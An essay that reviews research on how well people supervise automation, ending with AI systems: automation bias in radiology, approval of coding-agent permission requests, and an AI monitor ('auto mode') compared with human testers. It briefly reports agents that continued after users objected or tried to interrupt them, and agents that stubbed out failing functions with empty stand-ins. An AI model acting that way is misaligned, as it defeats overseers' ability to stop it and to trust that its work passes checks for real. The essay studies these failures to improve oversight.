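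Motivation seems to help when people have something to gain. In *Designing for human attention*, Sharpe and Tyndall describe an experiment in which researchers told tired participants that the time they had left on the task depended on how well they did. Their accuracy returned to its starting level. However, few employers can reward good monitoring by letting supervisors go home early.

Much shorter breaks than Mackworth's can help. In 1958 Jenkins had people watch a clock-like device for double steps and press a button whenever a light flashed. Without breaks, people detected fewer double steps as time went on and responded more slowly to the light. A 30-second break every five minutes made both declines much smaller. But the breaks took up about a tenth of the session, and on a real machine someone else would have to monitor it during the breaks.

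In *Rest is best*, Helton and Russell (2015) measured the effect of one short break. They showed 266 students a small oval every 1.2 seconds, and the students pressed a key when it appeared 25 mm from the centre of the screen instead of the usual 20 mm. After nearly two minutes, one group rested for 1.8 minutes with a countdown on the screen, one switched to watching for a letter, and one continued the original task. All of them then did the original task for a final 53 seconds.

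| What students did in the middle | Sensitivity (A′) before | Sensitivity (A′) after | Slowing of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 0.915 | 0.931 | 18 ms |
| Watched for a letter | 0.910 | 0.886 | 33 ms |
| Carried on | 0.908 | 0.883 | 70 ms |

Relative to each group's starting score, the students who rested finished about 0.04 higher on A′ than those who carried on. This is roughly half a standard deviation of the students' scores, a worthwhile gain from a short rest. However, A′ can change when only the criterion has moved, so part of the gain may reflect a greater readiness to respond. The final test was also too short to show how long the benefit lasts.

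Researchers disagree about whether people need rest or only a different task. In a study by Alejandro Lleras, reported by the Illinois News Bureau, people who twice broke off briefly to respond to digits showed no decline. *Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused* (Helton and Russell, 2012) challenged that conclusion. The 2015 experiment suggests that the type of second task matters, since students who switched to another monitoring task lost as much sensitivity as those who never stopped.

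Breaks can also fail if nobody says when they will end, because people then have to keep watching for the task to restart. Helton and Russell avoided this by using a countdown.

Many workplaces already rotate their monitoring staff. Air traffic control guidelines set breaks at intervals based on vigilance research, according to Sharpe and Tyndall, but basing a schedule on laboratory results does not show that controllers miss less. In one of the more realistic studies, soldiers spent three hours on simulated sentry duty, watching for pop-up silhouettes of enemy troops, and became slower to detect them. The researchers recommended limiting sentry duty to an hour or less but did not test whether the shorter duty solved the problem.

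### Feedback and planted targets

*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from a US National Research Council book about tank crews and other teams, found considerable evidence that people monitor better after training that cues them to targets or gives them feedback on their results. Feedback is easy to give in a laboratory because the experimenter knows when every signal occurred. It is harder to give to the supervisor of a reliable machine, who may go months without a failure and can't be told about one that nobody noticed.

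Real threats are rare in passengers' bags, so airports also show screeners artificial ones. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener reports the threat, the software shows that it was artificial. If the screener passes the bag, the software shows that they missed it. Screeners therefore see threats far more often than passengers bring them, and they learn how well they are detecting them.

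The laboratory evidence for the principle is good. In several experiments in the Research Council chapter, people trained with frequent signals continued to do better even when signals became rare. Wolfe and colleagues found something similar with simulated baggage in 2007. Short bursts of common targets with full feedback helped people keep a suitable criterion for reporting a target when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped.

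Planted targets mainly make people more willing to report, so they also produce more false alarms. If planted failures moved the hypothetical supervisor from the start of this account from the stricter criterion to the looser one, detection would rise from 27% to 80% of failures, and false alarms would rise from about one to about 50 per 1,000 checks. An airport can handle the extra false alarms by opening more bags, but a power station cannot shut down every time an operator has a doubt.

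Airports can measure how many planted threats their screeners find, but real bombs are so rare that nobody can directly measure how many more of them screeners find. Screeners may also learn to recognise the artificial pictures. Staging failures in a working plant is riskier than adding a picture to a bag's X-ray image, because an operator might mistake a real emergency for another test.

When the signal is always the same, practice can do more than shift the criterion. In a 1981 experiment by Fisk and Schneider, people trained over several hundred trials until they detected a target automatically, with little effort. Their performance then stayed stable throughout the watch. But a supervisor can practise only on failures that somebody has thought of.

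### Handing the task back for a while

People who do a task by hand for ten minutes must look at its instruments, and they may keep looking when the automation takes over again. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in 1996 over three half-hour sessions, with the kind of flight simulation used in the 1993 complacency experiment. Halfway through the second session, one group took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes. In another group, only those who had been monitoring poorly did.

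Before the period of manual control, all the groups detected few of the automation's failures. Afterward, both groups that had switched to manual control and back detected significantly more, while a comparison group used the automation throughout. The method requires few resources and, unlike a rest break, keeps everyone at the controls. But the researchers followed people for less than an hour after the manual period, so the study doesn't show how often an airline would need to repeat it.

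Switching between manual and automated control could itself worsen performance. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had people alternate between ten minutes of manual control and ten minutes with one of three tasks automated. Automating one task improved performance on some of the others, although the benefit shrank with practice. When people took the automated task back, they did it no worse than before it was automated. But with only six people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate decline.

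A second experiment in the same report was less encouraging. After people had supervised an engine monitor for 100 minutes, the researchers switched it off for the last 20, so malfunctions went uncorrected unless a person caught them. People who had worked with automation of constant reliability began to detect more malfunctions, but still fewer than those whose automation had varied in reliability. Detection may depend on whether people know that the task has become theirs or have to discover it.

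Other research on sudden workload changes gives no simple rule. The Research Council chapter reports that people who switched from a slow stream of events to a fast one did considerably worse than people who had the fast stream all along. In another experiment, people who took on a second monitoring task halfway through did as well as those who had been doing both, while those who dropped a task did worse for a time. A designer who wants to hand tasks back would have to test the particular handover.

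### Letting trainees see the automation fail

Seeing an automated aid fail during training can make people check its advice more thoroughly than a warning alone does. In a 2008 experiment, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey gave 24 people an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated spacecraft life-support system. All of them were told that it could fail, but only some saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. That group later checked significantly more of the readings needed to verify the aid's advice.

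This is one of the few remedies that help with diagnosis, because a person who verifies the advice can reject a wrong explanation before acting on it. However, participants in the experiment still did not check the advice completely, and some followed a wrong diagnosis. A crew with only a few seconds also does not have time to check.

Training may also help only with the kind of failure it includes. A trainee who has seen an aid misdiagnose a fault has a reason to question its diagnoses, but not necessarily to look for faults it never reported. Training would need to include both kinds of failure, and would probably need to be repeated, since after months of correct advice the trainee would come to trust the aid again. The benefit of varied simulator training for pilots may fade in the same way.

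### Alarms, and how few of them are true

An alarm relieves the supervisor of constant watching, but the rarity of faults works against it. Suppose that a system makes a million checks, 100 of which coincide with a real fault. Its alarm is very good: it sounds for 99% of faults and for only 1% of normal checks. Then

true alarms = 0.99 × 100 = 99

false alarms = 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

share of alarms that are true = 99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) = 0.98%.

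About one alarm in a hundred is true, even though the alarm is right on 99% of checks. An operator who has answered 50 false alarms in a row is sensible not to rush to the next.

The designer can raise the alarm's threshold to reduce false alarms, but the alarm will then miss more faults, which is the same trade-off a human observer faces. On the standard formulas, if the threshold is set so that half the alarms are true, an alarm of this quality would catch about 81 of the 100 faults and sound falsely about 81 times. It would be far more believable, but it would miss about 19 faults instead of the original's one.

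A likelihood alarm avoids choosing a single threshold by telling the operator how probable the fault is. Applied to the same example, it might work like this:

| Alarm level | True | False | Chance that the alarm is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fault likely" | 81 | 81 | 1 in 2 |
| "Fault possible" | 18 | 9,918 | 1 in 552 |

The operator can respond at once to the first level and look into the second when there is time. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested such alarms in 1988 while people steered a target and judged whether a set of numbers indicated a signal. The alarms used colours or spoken words to convey how likely a signal was. With them, people divided their attention between the tasks better and used the likelihood information in their decisions, and the extra detail did not necessarily add to their load.

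These alarms can't help operators catch the 18 faults in the lower level if operators learn to ignore that level. They also show only how likely a fault is. The new 737 MAX alert that identifies the failed angle-of-attack sensor should help more with diagnosis than one that gives a probability.

False alarms do not always make people ignore true ones. In 2009 Wickens and colleagues examined 495 alerts that warned US air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft. About 45% were false, but controllers at centres with more false alerts were no slower to respond and did not seem to neglect the true ones. They often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. Controllers can see the traffic, so they can check an alert at a glance. An operator who cannot look inside a reactor has less protection against a false alarm. The 45% share of false alerts was also far lower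 than the 99% in the example.

Designers can also make the failure easier to notice. The Research Council chapter reports that people catch more signals when the signals are stronger, and that lengthening a brief signal helps, up to a duration of about four seconds. Presenting the same signal to eye and ear works better than using either sense alone. A display can also show the normal value beside the current one, so the operator does not have to remember it. Much of this evidence comes from laboratories, but it is among the most consistent in the field.

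### A second person

If one monitor catches 70% of failures, two who miss things independently should together catch

1 − (0.30 × 0.30) = 91%.

The gain from adding a second monitor disappears if each relies on the other. If each person catches only 45% of failures, together they will catch about 70%, which is no better than one attentive person. Two monitors also raise more false alarms. If each does so on 5% of normal checks and either can sound the alarm, the rate for the pair is nearly 10%.

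Of the early studies of team monitoring that the Research Council chapter reviews, five found that teams detected more than people working alone, one found no advantage and one found that teams did worse. The chapter considers this evidence too mixed to strongly recommend team monitoring. In a 1969 study by Klinger, a second person improved the first person's performance only when the second could see how well the first was doing. A colleague who sits alongside without checking anything may therefore add little.

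A second human monitor is a better safeguard if they have a separate source of information. In Skitka and colleagues' study, two-person crews sharing one aid made as many automation errors as people working alone. Likewise, a second officer on the Royal Majesty plotting positions from the same GPS would have repeated the error.

### Watching the person who watches

Another approach is to detect when the supervisor has stopped paying attention and bring them back. Jenkins's experiment gave early evidence that this might be possible. When participants responded quickly to the light, they also detected the double steps best and made fewer false reports. A system could in principle use slow responses to one task as a sign of poor performance on another.

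Pupil size is a more direct measure of attention. Sharpe and Tyndall cite studies in which changes in pupil size tracked engagement with a task and could predict lapses. Other studies they cite linked attention to blood flow in the brain. They present these measures as promising, but operators would have to put up with the equipment while they work. Pupils also respond to light, which varies more in a car than in a laboratory.

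Cameras aimed at the driver's face are already common. Among the cars from about 2017 that Cabrall and colleagues compared, only Cadillac's system used one, and most of the others used the steering wheel to estimate attention. Since July 2024, the European Union has required new car models to warn distracted drivers, and it set July 2026 as the date for extending the requirement to all new cars.

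The best field result comes from a study of commercial truck fleets, published by Fitzharris and colleagues in 2017, that used cameras to detect signs of drowsiness such as closed eyes. Alarms in the cab were associated with about two-thirds fewer fatigue events than silent recording. When the employer also received the alerts and could contact the driver, the reduction was about 95%. However, the drivers were steering the trucks themselves rather than supervising automation, and the researchers counted fatigue events, not crashes.

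People who supervise an automated car can adapt to how it monitors them. In a study reported in 2024 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, 14 people using Tesla's Autopilot soon learned to respond before its warnings escalated, as intended. But as they got used to the system, they also did more things unrelated to driving, particularly just after a warning, when they could expect some time before the next.

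A camera makes it harder for drivers to pass an attention check by nudging the wheel, but it does not ensure that they respond safely. In January 2025 the US road safety regulator upgraded its investigation into Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel while a camera checks where they are looking. The investigation began after two night-time crashes into stationary vehicles killed three people. A camera can detect whether a driver is looking at the road, but not whether the driver has recognised a stopped car or realised that the automation won't brake for it.

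### Designs that do not wait for a person

In 2013 a commuter train in New York entered a curve much too fast and derailed, killing four people. Sharpe and Tyndall present the accident as a momentary lapse of attention, but US investigators concluded that the driver had fallen asleep because of an undiagnosed sleep disorder. A system that automatically braked trains going too fast for the track would have prevented the accident whether the driver was inattentive or asleep, and the investigators named its absence as a contributing factor.

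An automatic brake removes the need to notice, diagnose, decide and act for that one hazard. The redesigned MCAS does the same when its two sensors disagree. Sharpe and Tyndall argue more generally that designers should ask how to keep a system safe when attention lapses, rather than how to prevent every lapse.

Some cars combine the two approaches by warning the driver first and acting if the driver does not respond. In the Teslas that Cabrall and colleagues examined, the car began to slow down about 30 seconds after the first warning and switched on its hazard lights seven seconds later. That could save a driver who had fainted on an empty motorway. But at 120 km/h the car would travel a kilometre before it began to slow, so it would not protect the driver from an obstacle just ahead.

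A system can also fail safely only if it has a safe state to enter. Unlike a train, an aircraft cannot stop where it is and has to keep flying. Stopping a car in a fast lane can be dangerous too, and automatic braking in response to false alarms creates another hazard, which is why Uber delayed its test car's braking.

Cabrall and colleagues sorted the advice in influential studies of human supervision into six kinds. Around 70% or more of the studies suggested supporting people's thinking or making better use of information from their surroundings, and about half suggested training, selection or incentives. Fewer than about 5% suggested avoiding the supervisory role altogether. These percentages reflect what researchers chose to study, not which approach works best, and people who study human supervisors have a reason to look for ways to help them.

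## People supervising AI systems

A pilot can feel an aircraft diving before knowing why. Someone checking a diagnosis, a summary or code from an AI system usually gets no such sign, because a wrong answer tends to look as fluent and complete as a right one. Finding the mistake can mean redoing part of the work, so noticing that something is wrong and working out what it is become almost a single step. The checker often has more time than a pilot, since a draft can wait until somebody has read it, but careful checking takes effort, and people mostly use AI to save effort.

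Bainbridge's objection applies fully to AI systems, because owners ask people to check a machine chosen for working faster or better than people do. The research on faint signals applies less directly. Research on automation bias is more relevant, and some of the clearest evidence comes from medicine.

### Doctors who see a wrong answer

Radiologists grade how suspicious a mammogram looks on a standard scale called BI-RADS. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms, each with a suggested grade that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

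| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped the radiologists a good deal when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but hardly at all when it was right, so a hospital that tested them only on cases the AI got right could not have told the three groups apart. The AI was also wrong far more often than a good system would be, which gave the radiologists more reason than usual to be suspicious.

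A later trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025), tested whether training protects doctors from this bias. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which included judging its output critically. Each received six written cases with suggestions from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. If the planted errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 23 points. The trial was small, but it agrees with the older finding that warning people about automation bias does not remove it.

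### When a person and an AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, though the results varied between experiments.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
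|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People who are good at a task can often tell when the AI is wrong. People who do little better than chance at spotting fake reviews have no sound basis for overruling a system that is right 73% of the time, and the result gets worse when they do. Across the experiments, combining people with AI tended to improve results when the people were better than the AI and worsen them when the AI was better. This is a problem for human supervision in general, because the case for a human check weakens as the AI improves.

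Results also depend on how AI and people are combined. In a German breast-screening study of 463,094 women (Eisemann and colleagues, 2025), the software alerted radiologists when they were about to pass a scan it rated highly suspicious. Those alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists using the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, without recalling more women for further tests. The study was not randomised. In MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, AI marked suspicious areas and decided whether one or two radiologists read each scan. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and the AI group needed 44% fewer readings. The studies show that radiologists do better with AI, but because neither measured the AI by itself, they don't show whether radiologists improve on it.

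In the German design, the person and the machine check each other's judgement. Zöller and colleagues (2025) instead used no supervision. They used a formula to combine separate diagnoses by doctors and five language models on more than 2,000 written cases. Mixed groups did better than groups of only doctors or only models, largely because doctors and models made different mistakes. A doctor who has already seen the AI's answer is less likely to give an independent opinion.

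### What happens to the skill

During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one, is a standard measure of quality. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. It compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

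This looks like the fading of skill that Bainbridge predicted, but three months is a short time for experts to lose so much. The centres also did far more examinations in the second period (1,382, counting those with AI), so the doctors may have been more hurried or their patients different. Even with the AI on, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first period. Such software generally raises detection in randomised trials, so something besides lost skill probably contributed. The doctors may also have got into the habit of waiting for the software to highlight something, which they could presumably unlearn faster than they could rebuild a lost skill.

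People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar set of programming tools, some with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those who had used AI scored 50% and the others 67%. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, which a supervisor of AI-written code also has to do.

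### Approving what an agent does

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task. Many agents stop to ask permission before certain actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of these requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites an earlier figure of 93%.

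A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect supervisor would approve 99.9% of requests. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they evidently object when the question concerns their project and the answer is in plain language.

Anthropic also ran a direct test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one permission request on screen with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic compared the testers with "auto mode", in which a second AI system decides whether each action may go ahead, and which blocked 89% of the same commands. The published totals are enough to calculate how the two sets of decisions overlapped.

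| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 6 of the 116 it missed (5%). Requiring both to approve each command would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%. A second check adds little when it is weak and tends to miss the same things as the first.

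The 89% is hard to judge because Anthropic was defending a change to its own product and gives no false-alarm rate for either side of this comparison. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. Still, 13.6% is so low that better motivation would have to raise it enormously to make this a dependable safeguard.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This resembles a vigilance decrement, or people's tendency to require stronger evidence before reporting a signal when signals are rare. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, and people who click through requests quickly may be more likely to reach the fiftieth, so the drop may partly reflect differences between testers.

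People also seem to overrate their own care. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of the software practitioners surveyed believed they read permission requests carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Code review can miss harmful actions, because an agent can delete data or read a password file without leaving any trace in the code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than others. Knowing about the risk did not make people careful, though heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests.

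Users also can't judge some requests from the text alone. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not show what the action would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but authorises whatever code the file contains, so even an attentive user would need to open the file to know what they were approving.

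As users of AI agents gain experience, they tend to stop approving each step and instead watch for problems. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic analysis of millions of interactions. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of work steps to 9%. Experienced users may be intervening when it matters, but these figures do not show how often they failed to intervene when they should have. Like pilots monitoring an autopilot, they risk noticing a problem too late.

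Intervening doesn't always stop an AI agent either. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of reported incidents, counts 25 in which the agent carried on or made things worse after the user objected, and 17 in which it continued after an attempt to interrupt it.

### Errors that give no sign

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people notice mistakes in an AI agent's code. Thirty-six people completed programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a defect that the checks missed. Participants readily found the defects that made the checks fail. They often overlooked those the checks missed, and were often highly confident when they did.

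Participants usually appeared to be checking the work, but some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others misread evidence of it. Counting how often a supervisor opens a file or runs a test would therefore overstate the quality of supervision. In interviews before the experiment, regular AI users said they judged an agent's work mainly by whether the result ran. One said that an invented citation "snapped me out of it", but a silent defect has no such obvious sign to alert people.

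Professional developers use similar shortcuts. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that some treat passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct. This is reasonable when the tests are thorough and someone other than the agent wrote them, but it misses any error the tests do not cover. Lovable, a service whose agent builds applications, produced a login check that blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, more than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

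An AI system can also get slightly worse without making any glaring error. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, with 60 people who used an automated aid to inspect phone screens for scratches. The aid was initially right either 75% or 90% of the time. Its accuracy then stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points, and participants pressed a button if they thought it had declined. The table gives the fitted model's estimates of how often an average participant would have pressed the button within 100 screens.

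| Aid's original reliability | No decline | 5-point decline | 10-point decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 31% | 68% | 91% |
| 90% | 9% | 55% | 94% |

People were slower to report a small decline in the more accurate aid, as research on complacency would suggest, but they also raised far fewer false alarms. They were better at telling a 5-point decline from none (a signal detection d′ of about 1.5, compared with 1.0 for the less accurate aid) but had a stricter criterion for reporting one. Their greater sensitivity makes sense because going from 10 errors in 100 to 15 is a bigger proportional change than going from 25 to 30.

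These participants checked all of the aid's answers, so they had plenty of evidence. Someone who accepts most of an AI system's answers without reading them would probably take much longer to notice the same decline.

### More code than people can read

Even a careful supervisor can check only a limited amount of work. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling their output with AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are bundles of proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews, and it came close to the target in April 2026. By then the number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to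 handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

If the volume rose 3.1-fold, the number of pull requests that got a written comment rose by about two-thirds (3.1 × 21 ÷ 39 = 1.67), so reviewers did not do less work. But the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold (3.1 × 32 ÷ 11 = 9.0). These figures are rough because the volume and the percentages may not have exactly the same starting point.

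The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, nor did the relative frequency of bug fixes soon after an AI-written change. The AI reviewers may have caught the errors that people used to catch, or many of the human reviews may never have caught much. He and colleagues also point out that these measures do not capture defects, incidents or how easy the code will be to maintain. The company was unusually well suited to AI, with unlimited access to the tools and many new projects, so other companies may do worse.

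A more extreme case is Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he used up to 64 copies of an AI model at a time to translate it from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns it and makes the model. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and the job took 11 days:

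535,496 ÷ 11 = about 48,700 lines a day.

In a study of 2,500 code reviews at Cisco, published in 2006 by the software company SmartBear, reviewers who read faster than 450 lines an hour usually found fewer defects than average. At that speed, one day's code would take 108 hours to review, which would fill an eight-hour day for more than 13 people. The true review load was higher, because the finished change added 1,009,272 lines, which would take one person about 2,240 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. At its peak, the system wrote 1,300 lines a minute, enough to take nearly three hours to review.

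Sumner could not have read it all carefully, and he relied mostly on other checks. The Rust compiler, which rejects many kinds of memory error, produced about 16,000 error messages for the AI to work through. Bun's existing tests, which contain more than a million individual checks, did not depend on the program's language, so they could test the new version against the behaviour of the old. Two further copies of the model reviewed each change, with instructions to find reasons it was wrong. They saw the change but not the reasoning behind it.

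Sumner's main role in this process was supervisory control, in almost the original sense of the term. He read much of the code alongside the original, checked that the AI reviewers were catching real discrepancies and confirmed that the tests were running. When the agents began replacing functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins, he changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

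Sumner merged the code when its tests were passing on every platform, but he later counted 19 regressions, or things that had worked before and no longer did. Many came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, a necessary step was inside a check that Rust removes from release versions, so the code worked in testing but failed for users. A person comparing the two versions side by side could easily have missed the problem too.

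All 19 have been fixed, and Sumner says the new version also fixes 128 older bugs. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, found traces of the Rust code in the released version of Claude Code, so the code was in wide use. This is good evidence that a large job can succeed without line-by-line human review. But a translation can be checked against a working original. For a new program, somebody has to decide how it should behave and write tests for that, and if the same AI writes the code and the tests, one misunderstanding can make both wrong.

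Using several AI reviewers has a similar weakness. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared criticisms of scientific papers by AI systems and by people. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same point 20.9% of the time, versus 3.4% for two people and 5.1% for a person and an AI. If code review is similar, replacing the second AI reviewer with a person would add more new criticisms but take far longer.

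### What Article 14 asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI, which includes systems used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Most coding agents fall outside that category. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) explains that oversight measures have to match the system's risks and the setting where it is used.

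The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, detect when it goes wrong, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article also requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

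These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

The evidence suggests that the clause on automation bias is the weakest part of Article 14. The doctors in Pakistan had studied how to judge AI output critically, and the developers who knew about security incidents approved more actions without looking closely. The article's duty to make errors detectable is more promising, because people do find failures they can see. But it does not specify what share of errors an overseer must catch, or require anyone to measure the share caught.

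### Does requiring oversight make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, such as recognising a bad recommendation and overruling it for the right reasons. He argued that the policies therefore do harm, because they make it acceptable for a government to use an algorithm that would otherwise seem too flawed or too controversial. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the official overseeing the algorithm, who had little control, rather than on the agency that chose the system or the company that built it.

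Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

The first part of his argument fits most of the experiments described here. The second is harder to test, since nobody knows which systems governments would have abandoned without the promise of a human check. But the 737 MAX is a close parallel, because Boeing and the FAA counted on pilots to make up for a weak design, and much of the debate after the crashes was about the pilots' mistakes.

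Supporters of oversight rules can reply that without them, an agency might run the same flawed algorithm with nobody able to reverse its decisions. Even an overseer who misses most errors can still help someone who complains and brings new evidence, because the overseer then doesn't have to notice the problem alone. This argument supports a right to appeal more strongly than a requirement that someone approve every decision in advance.

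Article 14 also addresses part of Green's criticism by placing duties on the company that builds the system. Elsewhere, the Act requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as they can, so oversight is not supposed to be the only protection. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of AI*, Johann Laux accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and proposes institutions that guard against this through collective decisions and outside scrutiny of the overseers.

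Green's demand for evidence is practical and compatible with such rules. An employer could plant known errors in an AI system's output, as airports do with pictures of weapons and Anthropic did with dangerous commands. It could then record how many errors its staff catch and how many correct answers they reject. If staff caught 13.6% of the planted errors, the employer would find it hard to present their oversight to a regulator as a safeguard.
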